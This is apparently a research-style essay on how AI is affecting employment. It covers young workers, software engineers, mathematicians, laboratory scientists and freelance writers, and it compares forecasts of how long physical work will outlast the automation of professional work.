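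The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because both affect desk work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened greatly once they took remote work into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with ADP's payroll data and found the opposite. Remote work lost most of its importance, while AI kept its own. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the data sets, and there is no obvious way to tell which result is right.

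Outsourcing is a related possible cause, because an employer who can let someone work from home can often hire someone abroad. But young workers also did worse in jobs that are exposed to AI and have to be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is evidence that neither outsourcing nor remote work is the only cause, though outsourcing could still have reduced hiring in software or accounting.

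Adjusting for education shrinks the gap most, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. If universities produced less capable graduates after the pandemic and employers therefore hired fewer of them, employment would have fallen in exposed occupations, where most graduates work. The adjustment would then rightly remove a false effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that people acquire at university, the adjustment would hide part of AI's real effect. The data can't distinguish well between these explanations because there are hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

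Young people without degrees are a useful comparison because they are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weakness. A general slowdown in hiring would raise unemployment in both groups, because people looking for their first job depend most on new openings. But it doesn't as easily explain why young people's employment fell in exposed jobs and rose in others.

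Comparing places or firms that use AI with those that don't might eventually help show how AI affects employment. Among young workers in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states where they use it least. But the states with the heaviest use probably include some with many technology firms, which had other reasons to stop hiring. Similarly, firms that adopt AI may already have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

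Interest rates and a slump limited to technology therefore do not explain the whole gap well. Remote work, changes in education and AI all remain plausible explanations, and they may have acted together. The last row of the table is consistent with either no effect of AI on young workers or a decline as large as the original estimate.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Denmark's government keeps detailed records of everyone's employment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked those records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, which asked about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

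This design avoids a weakness of the American payroll study, which measures how exposed an occupation is to AI but not whether a particular worker's employer uses it. However, the earnings of people with jobs provide little information about people whom employers never hired. The surveys also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can do far more of a job without help.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. Since the pandemic and rising interest rates also affected both countries, the similarity doesn't show that AI was responsible.

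### The order up to mid-2026

Experienced engineers, scientists, lawyers and managers have mostly gained jobs, while bookkeepers and receptionists have lost them, so the records don't support the claim that AI displaces the most highly trained people first. They give more support to the looser claim that desk workers lose jobs before physical workers. Young people's employment fell in the occupations exposed to AI and grew in the less exposed ones, which include most physical work.

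Junior professionals complicate this because they have long educations but little experience. New computer science graduates have studied for longer than most bookkeepers, yet their job prospects have also worsened. Years of experience in the job therefore seem to matter more than years of study.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports from ADP's data that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 fell by 1.7% in the year to April 2026, while it grew by 2% for those aged 35 to 40. This may suggest that the decline is spreading to older workers, but reduced hiring of young people can also lower employment in older age groups later. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out are now in their late twenties. If firms didn't hire them then, those firms will have fewer thirty-year-olds in a few years, even if AI never replaces anyone with experience.

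Dismissals of established professionals, or falling employment among people over 35, would be better evidence that AI has begun to displace them. Neither had appeared in ADP's records by June 2026. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a possible early sign in California, where a study of unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

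## Engineers, scientists and writers compared

People most often expect AI to displace software engineers, scientists and writers first. AI has changed the work of all three, but its effects on their employment differ. In 2026, employers were advertising more jobs for experienced programmers, while freelance writers were losing clients and many young mathematicians were thinking of leaving academic research.

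### Software engineers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are code changes that a developer proposes and others check before they go into the product.

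The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and his colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or for unrelated reasons. The company also offered unusually good conditions for AI, with no limit on spending on AI tools and a lot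 of new code. In projects started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

Developers' main remaining task was checking the code, and they couldn't keep up, so the company automated much of it. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Judging by how many changes were reversed, this doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, but that count leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

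The company doesn't seem to have needed fewer developers. Its total pull requests roughly tripled while output per developer doubled, so about 50% more people must have been submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before.

AI tools may increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now use it privately. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes, which is the 180% rise in coding activity that news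 reports quote. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that follows the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below one, the scarcer input holds back production. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

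output = 1 ÷ ∛(½ × 1/c³ + ½ × 1/h³)

where c is the amount of code and h is the human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26%, and no amount of extra code would raise it noticeably further. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the model that Demirer and colleagues use links several such stages.

This limit lasts only as long as people do the later stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was doing much of the reviewing within months, so the elasticity estimated from one generation of tools may not hold for the next.

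Customer demand may be a more lasting limit. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. A growing share of them attracted hardly any users. If this were true of all software, cheaper programming would eventually reduce the number of programmers, because employment stays level only if customers want enough of the extra output. But app stores don't include the software that companies commission for their own use, and demand for that may be much larger.

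### Jobs for software engineers

US employers have started advertising more programming jobs again, mostly for experienced people. Advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while those for all jobs fell by 7%, according to *AI and Job Postings* (2026) by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developer advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to mid-2026. In early 2026 they made up 69% of all software advertisements, compared with about 14% of advertisements across the economy.

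Hiring records are less encouraging. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. At technology companies worldwide, engineering openings grew by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026 and were fewer than in March. Rachitsky thinks companies are struggling to find excellent engineers. Alternatively, engineers may now change jobs less often, which would reduce hiring without reducing the number employed.

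Pay doesn't suggest a collapse either. Growth in developers' advertised wages was volatile but rising up to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

Beginners have the most trouble, as the payroll data on young workers also suggest. *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (Stinebrickner-Kauffman, 2025) draws on more than 25 interviews with engineers, managers and others in the industry. Many said their companies had practically stopped hiring junior engineers and data analysts. One manager didn't think AI was making the team more productive yet, but said executives expected it to do entry-level work within a year. A junior engineer is a long-term investment, so an employer may stop hiring juniors before AI can replace them.

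Interviewees also said that experienced engineers had become more valuable because they could quickly spot problems in a large piece of AI-written code. This is plausible, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output. If seniors have an advantage, it may be in judging code, which a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

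Other engineers can't test their work as easily as programmers, who can run a thousand tests in a minute. A civil engineer can't build several versions of a bridge to compare them. Simulations help, but somebody still has to examine the ground, inspect the construction and take legal responsibility for the design. We should therefore expect AI to take over calculations and drawings in civil or mechanical engineering well before it takes over whole projects. In the occupational figures discussed earlier, employment of engineers in general was still growing, and faster than before.

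### Mathematicians

Mathematics is the science in which AI has come closest to doing experts' central task. As late as February 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer considered the subject quite "safe" because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), the blog that quoted him, agreed but warned that this could change quickly.

In May, a language model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. An AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September, and OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other problems in October. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The work took about six weeks, according to the Chinese report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*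 (凤凰网, 2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

Mathematicians still have to understand what AI has proved. The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, and a computer had confirmed every step before people could work out the ideas behind it. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, connect results to the rest of the subject, and teach.

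Nearly 70% of the young mathematicians who answered a survey in autumn 2026 said the probability that they would continue in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts). According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post. More than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, according to 凤凰网.

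These numbers don't describe mathematicians in general. Brandenberger and colleagues circulated the survey through departments, group chats and word of mouth, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. They call it an informal "temperature check" rather than rigorous data collection. The answers are also about intentions and expectations, not jobs lost. However, nearly all the responses came in before OpenAI's October release, and all came in before the Riemann proof, so opinion may have become gloomier since.

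In their written answers, respondents described several ways AI could reduce the number of posts. One imagined an administrator choosing between spending 2,000 on AI for a professor and 40,000 a year on a postdoc. Others feared that hiring committees would start to expect dozens of papers, which would favour people who could afford the best models. Of the respondents who paid for a subscription, 62% used at least some of their own money.

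AI might also remove the easy problems that students learn from. One respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed someone to do. AI could now do them easily, but if it had done them then, the respondent would have lost a research project and a mentor. So a department could keep its professors and still train fewer people to succeed them.

Established mathematicians risk less, because those with permanent posts can gain from faster research without competing for their next job. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of a career, and has used it to prove theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes.

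Nobody yet knows how universities will respond to AI that can prove theorems. They employ mathematicians partly to teach, and students will still need teachers. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, funders could pay for fewer researchers, but one respondent found it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI's output.

### Laboratory scientists

A laboratory scientist's results depend on experiments, which take time and usually need someone to handle equipment or living things. AI can suggest a drug that might slow ageing in mice, but researchers still have to wait for the mice to age.

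Suppose a project takes twelve months, with three for reading, planning and analysis and nine for experiments. If AI did all the desk work instantly, the project would still take nine months, so the laboratory could complete only a third more projects each year. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that researchers needed fewer. But however good the plan, they would still have to test it if nobody could calculate the result in advance.

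Scientists in the same laboratory may therefore have very different prospects. One who analyses genetic data all day is more like a programmer, and one who operates on animals is more like a surgeon. A laboratory could need fewer analysts and more technicians if AI proposed experiments faster than people could run them. So far, employment of life scientists has been growing faster than before, according to the occupational figures in the previous section.

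### Writers and translators

Clients already accept AI output for a lot of commercial writing, including product descriptions, routine translations and simple marketing copy. People still do most interviews and investigations, and decide what a publication or company should say. Many writers are freelancers, so online marketplaces provide some of the best evidence of what clients still buy.

The most detailed study covers Upwork, one of the largest of these marketplaces. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts there from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models.

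Siddiq and Zhang also found that, in the most exposed categories, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire. Hourly rates became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This fits the idea that AI could make professionals more interchangeable, though the change is modest and a good reputation still helps.

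Counts of advertised projects show much larger falls. The data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found declines of 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. Eleven of the twelve main categories shrank, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Vollna's counts don't separate AI from other causes. Clients may have moved to other websites, for example, which would reduce projects on Upwork without reducing freelance work overall.

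However, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. These are the translations, posters and small website changes that a client can now try to make without hiring anyone.

Some freelancers have found new work using AI, but it doesn't necessarily pay well. 虎嗅网 reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both findings could be true, because AI projects can pay more than other projects and still pay less than they did a year earlier. OpenAI and Upwork benefit if freelancers believe that AI creates work for them.

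Ионина (2026) reports in *Злоба пера*, an article in the newspaper Izvestia, that researchers at Russia's Higher School of Economics found a decline in freelance writing but no comparable fall in marketing or programming. Employers were giving routine writing to other staff who used AI and expecting the remaining writers to have broader skills. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interviews describe something similar in software, where product managers had begun to build small features without an engineer.

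Writers' own accounts are bleaker than most of the statistics. *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (Chan, 2025) describes stories that journalist Brian Merchant collected from copywriters who had lost regular clients, closed agencies or seen their rates collapse since late 2022. These stories show how displacement happens but not how common it is, because writers who are doing well have less reason to respond.

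Freelance journalists' rates have barely changed since 2000, according to data from the National Writers Union (Novak and byers, 2026, *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000*). Because this stagnation began long before ChatGPT, stagnant pay in 2026 is weak evidence of an AI effect.

Salaried writers have lost jobs too. US creative industries shed more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including over 70,000 in written publishing, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Every digital creative industry declined while in-person entertainment kept growing, which Politano considers perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. But social media creators have also been taking audiences from traditional media, which would produce the same pattern. Newspapers and magazines had already been cutting jobs for decades, and media companies rarely admit how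 much they use AI.

### Do AI companies automate familiar work first?

Stinebrickner-Kauffman suggests that AI companies will automate engineering early because their own staff are engineers. They know what good code looks like, use the tools themselves and notice at once when something fails. By contrast, a company building AI for hospitals must first learn how hospitals work.

This is plausible, but Stinebrickner-Kauffman gives three other reasons to expect the same result: easy testing, plentiful training data and AI companies' wish to speed up their own research. All four reasons apply to programming, so we can't tell from its early automation which one matters most.

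Work that is familiar but harder to test is more informative. OpenAI's staff presumably know all their own research work well, yet its agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that serves models to users. Familiarity can't explain that difference. It also can't easily explain why language models learned copywriting and translation early, since few AI engineers have done either job. Models learned both early because the internet is full of text.

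AI companies also employ product managers and recruiters, and demand for both has risen. Product manager openings were at their highest in nearly four years in Rachitsky's data, and technology recruiter openings had almost quadrupled since mid-2023. This shows that working near AI developers doesn't by itself put a job at risk, but not that AI is bad at these jobs' tasks.

Familiarity probably influences where companies put their effort. If it were the main reason for programming's lead, companies could catch up in law or medicine fairly quickly by hiring lawyers and doctors to advise them. If the main reason is that code is easy to test, the lead could last much longer.

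### What best explains the differences

The table compares the professions on the features most likely to matter.

| | Software engineers | Mathematicians | Laboratory scientists | Freelance writers and translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a computer check the work? | Often, with tests | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Rarely without an experiment | Only for simple errors |
| Is there demand for more output? | Unclear: more apps, but no more use of new ones | Uncertain: it depends mostly on funders | Probably, but experiments limit it | Limited by readers' time |
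| How are people paid? | Mostly salaries | Salaries, often temporary for juniors | Salaries, often temporary for juniors | By the project or hour |
| Is physical work needed? | Almost none | None | A lot | Little, except for some reporting |
| What has happened to jobs? | More senior openings, few for juniors | Juniors expect fewer posts | Growth among life scientists | Fewer projects, more competition on price |

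Whether a computer can check a profession's output helps explain how soon AI matches its experts, but not who loses work. Proofs are the easiest of these products to check, but there is little evidence so far that universities employ fewer mathematicians. Good writing is hard to check by computer, yet writers have clearly lost work.

Employers can therefore replace workers whom AI hasn't surpassed and keep experts whom it has. A shop owner might choose an AI-written product description over a professional's better one because it is good enough and almost free. A university might keep a mathematician even if AI is better at proving theorems, because it also needs someone to teach, supervise students and judge which results matter.

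Physical work helps explain why laboratory scientists differ from mathematicians, but not why programmers differ from writers, since both work at desks. Demand for more output probably matters too, but it doesn't clearly separate writers from programmers. Readers have limited time, and research that Demirer and colleagues cite found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. People's use of new apps hasn't grown either.

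How people are paid seems to explain the differences best. A client who buys one translation can stop buying as soon as AI produces an acceptable one, but an employer who pays a salary buys many tasks and usually still needs someone for those AI can't do. Comparing freelance and salaried technology workers supports this. Freelance IT and networking projects on Upwork fell nearly as much as writing projects in 2025, while employers' advertisements for software developers rose. The comparison is imperfect, because IT and networking covers more than programming and small freelance projects tend to be simpler than an employee's work.

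In the Russian study, freelance programmers avoided the decline that freelance writers suffered, which suggests that freelancing alone doesn't explain the losses. One possible reason is that most clients can judge whether a paragraph is good enough, but few can tell whether a program is safe, so most still have a reason to pay someone who can.

Junior employees are in some ways more like freelancers than like their senior colleagues, because they often get small, well-defined tasks that somebody else checks, such as a simple database query or a routine piece of code. AI can take over such tasks without anyone having to redesign the rest of the work. That would explain why junior software engineers struggle to find work while senior ones are in demand, and why young mathematicians worry about losing the small problems that beginners used to start with.

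## What the interval means and what forecasters expect

The interval claim concerns how many more years plumbers, cooks and nurses would keep their jobs after AI takes over most professional work. The answer depends on which events start and end the count, and forecasters have chosen very different ones.

### Three versions of the interval

The capability interval runs from the date when AI can do most professional work to the date when machines can do most paid work of any kind. The automation interval runs from the date when machines actually do most professional work to the date when they do most paid work of any kind, which is broad automation. The displacement interval is based on job losses, and could run, for example, from the date when the number of professionals has halved to the date when the number of all workers has halved.

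These could differ by decades, as in this imaginary economy:

| | Professional work | All paid work | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most of it | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| Machines do most of it | 2037 | 2062 | 25 years |
| Half the jobs have gone | 2042 | 2087 | 45 years |

Suppose that in 2035 a company shows that its robot can do almost any physical job, but it has made only a few hundred of them. Factories need another 27 years to build enough robots to do most of the work. Because the robots make building and repairs cheaper, customers order much more of both, and many builders and plumbers keep working alongside the robots for 25 years after that. An 18-year-old who turned down a plumbing apprenticeship in 2030 because a forecaster had correctly put the interval at five years could probably have worked as a plumber until retirement.

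The automation interval equals the capability interval, plus the delay in adopting machines for all paid work, minus the delay in adopting AI for professional work. In the example, that is 5 + 27 − 7 = 25 years. Slow adoption therefore lengthens the interval only if it delays the automation of other work more than that of professional work. If both delays were 27 years, the automation interval would be five years, the same as the capability interval, but both kinds of automation would come 27 years after machines became capable of them. If licensing laws and cautious clients delayed automation of the professions by 40 years, machines would do most paid work eight years before they did most professional work.

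The displacement interval may never end. If an economy grows to do five times as much work and machines do 80% of it, people have as much work as before.

### Does broad automation require every job to go?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, expects desk jobs to go first. He told a podcast that physical jobs such as plumbing will take longer, but that this is "only a temporary thing", as Royle (2025) reports in *The scientist that helped create AI*. He reasons that companies will collect more data as they deploy more robots, and can use it to improve the robots, unless a scientific obstacle stops AI from getting better. Royle adds that everyone's job will be affected within five years, but the quotations from Bengio give no such date, and affecting a job is much less than eliminating it.

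Other people expect some work to stay human indefinitely, because customers may prefer a person or the law may require one. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still watch humans play. Parents may want a human nursery teacher, and voters may refuse to let a machine pass laws.

Bengio's argument doesn't really answer this, because more robot data wouldn't change whether parents want a robot. But preferences and laws can change. People who grew up with machine carers might not mind one in old age, and a legislature could allow AI judges for small claims. Whether such work stays human permanently depends mostly on people's future attitudes, and there is little evidence either way about those.

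Broad automation requires only that machines do most of the work. A world that still has human judges, priests and footballers could easily meet that condition. If human work grows into a large part of the economy, it becomes harder to judge whether the condition is met, because the answer then depends on how we measure work.

Suppose a household spends $900 a month on things that machines will later make and $100 on services it wants from people. Machines then cut the price of the first group by 90%. The household buys three times as much of it, for $270, and spends the other $730 on music lessons, carers and live theatre. Machines now do 27% of the work if it is valued at the new prices, but 79% at the old prices. Someone who forecasts when machines will do "most work" should therefore say whether they mean most of what people buy, valued at the old prices, or most of what they spend.

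### The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey

The best-known forecasts of the end point come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

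Grace and colleagues asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both questions therefore concern the end of the capability interval, but they set a stricter threshold than the ability to do most work.

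| Question | Number of answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, which makes little sense if we take the questions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. If machines could do every one of these tasks better and more cheaply in 2047, they could do the whole job in 2047 too.

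Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know its cause, but they suggest several possibilities. They told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also asked the occupation group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may not have thought about physical work until they read the word "occupation". Others may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

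If people thought of desk work when they read "tasks" and of all work when they read "occupations", the 69-year gap would reflect how much longer they expect physical work to take. But the occupation group also had to name an existing job that would be among the last to become automatable, and they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, sport and media (39). If they had seen robotics as the main obstacle, they would surely have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing.

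The gap also doesn't seem to reflect a stable belief about a real interval. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected full automation of labour in 122 years, or around 2138. That was 77 years after the date they gave for machines being able to do every task. The gap grew to 104 years in the 2022 survey and shrank to 69 a year later, although the questions had hardly changed. It seems mostly to show how strongly the wording affects people's answers.

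The forecasts also depended on how researchers were asked to answer. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the task question, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, has added to the confusion. It explains the later date by stating that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have included deployment in their estimates, but Grace and colleagues had told them not to.

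*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the two questions and uses the median expert instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date does not show how sharply respondents disagreed. On the occupation question, many thought full automation by 2100 was almost certain, many others thought it was almost impossible, and fewer were in between.

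The survey is also a poor guide to the order of automation. In 2023, researchers expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. Three years later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, while electricians were still wiring new houses. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers greatly underestimated progress in their own kind of work, but this doesn't show whether their dates for physical work are also too late.

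AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2026 review still relied on the 2023 figures.

### When the interval might start

Most recent forecasts cover only desk work, so at best they date the start of the interval. Their dates still differ by decades, partly because the forecasts use different criteria for what AI must be able to do.

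Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers evaluate AI's work and found broad, gradual improvement. They estimate that for text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. But they counted minimally sufficient work as a success, and much of what professionals do isn't text-based.

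The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter standard. It regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, it asked them about an AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's non-physical tasks. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

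If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The condition matters, and news reports could easily omit it when quoting 2050. For someone who held exactly the median expert's views, the overall chance would reach 50% only in about 2057. That is the 80% chance that it happens multiplied by the 62.5% chance that, if it does, it happens by then.

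Neither date quite matches when AI can do most professional work. AI could reach that point well before 2050 if it mastered law, accounting and engineering but was still worse than the best people in a few other occupations. But few employers would replace an accountant with an AI that costs five times as much.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own job AI could do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff answered 80% or more, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress in general, but this comparison exaggerates the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's staff work at computers, while US workers include cooks and roofers, who could expect equally fast progress and still expect to do most of their own work in 2030.

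FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks when 15 forecasters, including Amodei, Bengio and the users of the prediction site Metaculus, expect AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group that FutureSearch also tracks, reports slightly earlier dates still.

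FutureSearch chose people who publish precise forecasts and update them, so they don't represent experts in general. Some of them also used rather different definitions, as FutureSearch acknowledges. The forecasts changed direction repeatedly within three years, which suggests that the dates depend heavily on how impressive the latest models are.

Ege Erdil expected a later start than many people in AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years, or around 2045, until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. Doing all remote work is again a stricter condition than doing most professional work.

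### Forecasts of the interval itself

Subtracting the median forecast of the start from the median forecast of the end can give the wrong interval, even when the definitions match. For example, three forecasters might expect the interval to run from 2030 to 2060, from 2040 to 2045, and from 2050 to 2052. Their median start is 2040 and their median end is 2052, which suggests 12 years. But the intervals they expect are 30, 5 and 2 years, with a median of 5. It is better to ask each forecaster for the interval directly, but hardly anyone has done so.

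Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came fairly close to asking about this interval. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly automate. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, rising to 60% in ten years. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. By these medians, machines need 15 years to get from 60% to 90% of tasks and another 25 to get from 90% to 99%. Defining broad automation as 99% of tasks rather than 90% therefore adds 25 years to the interval, even if the forecast for the technology stays the same. The survey didn't separate professional from physical tasks, however, so 60% of tasks isn't the same as most professional work.

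In 2023, Tom Davidson modelled a shorter interval for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to automate all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20%. He then simulated how quickly investment and better algorithms would provide that increase, and got a median of three years.

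Multiplying effective compute by 10,000 in three years means increasing it more than twentyfold each year. The same increase would take four years at tenfold a year, and more than eight at threefold. Davidson expects such rapid growth partly because AI would help with AI research. He thinks AI will automate that research earlier than the rest of the economy, so when it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of the research.

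Davidson's answer changes if he counts only the move from 20% to 100% of AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives this a 10% chance of taking less than a year, a 30% chance of taking less than three years and a 70% chance of taking less than ten. The factor of 10,000 is also a guess, and a larger one would lengthen the interval. More importantly, the model covers only cognitive tasks, so it supports the view that AI could overtake most desk workers within a few years of each other but doesn't show how soon manual workers such as plumbers would follow.

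The forecasts most relevant to displacement come from a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey ended in February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. The economists expected it to fall by 2050 to 59.2% if AI progresses slowly and to 55.0% if it progresses rapidly, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

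Most adults would therefore still have a job or be looking for one in 2050, even with rapid progress. But participation is a poor measure of displacement, because someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another still counts as participating. The economists also expected clerks, assemblers and machine operators to have some of the worst employment prospects up to 2030, which doesn't fit the claim that the highly trained go first.

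The table shows which part of the interval each forecast covers.

| Forecast | What it concerns | Result | Part of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Most text-based tasks, at minimal quality | 88–97% success by 2030 | Start |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 | Start, strictly defined |
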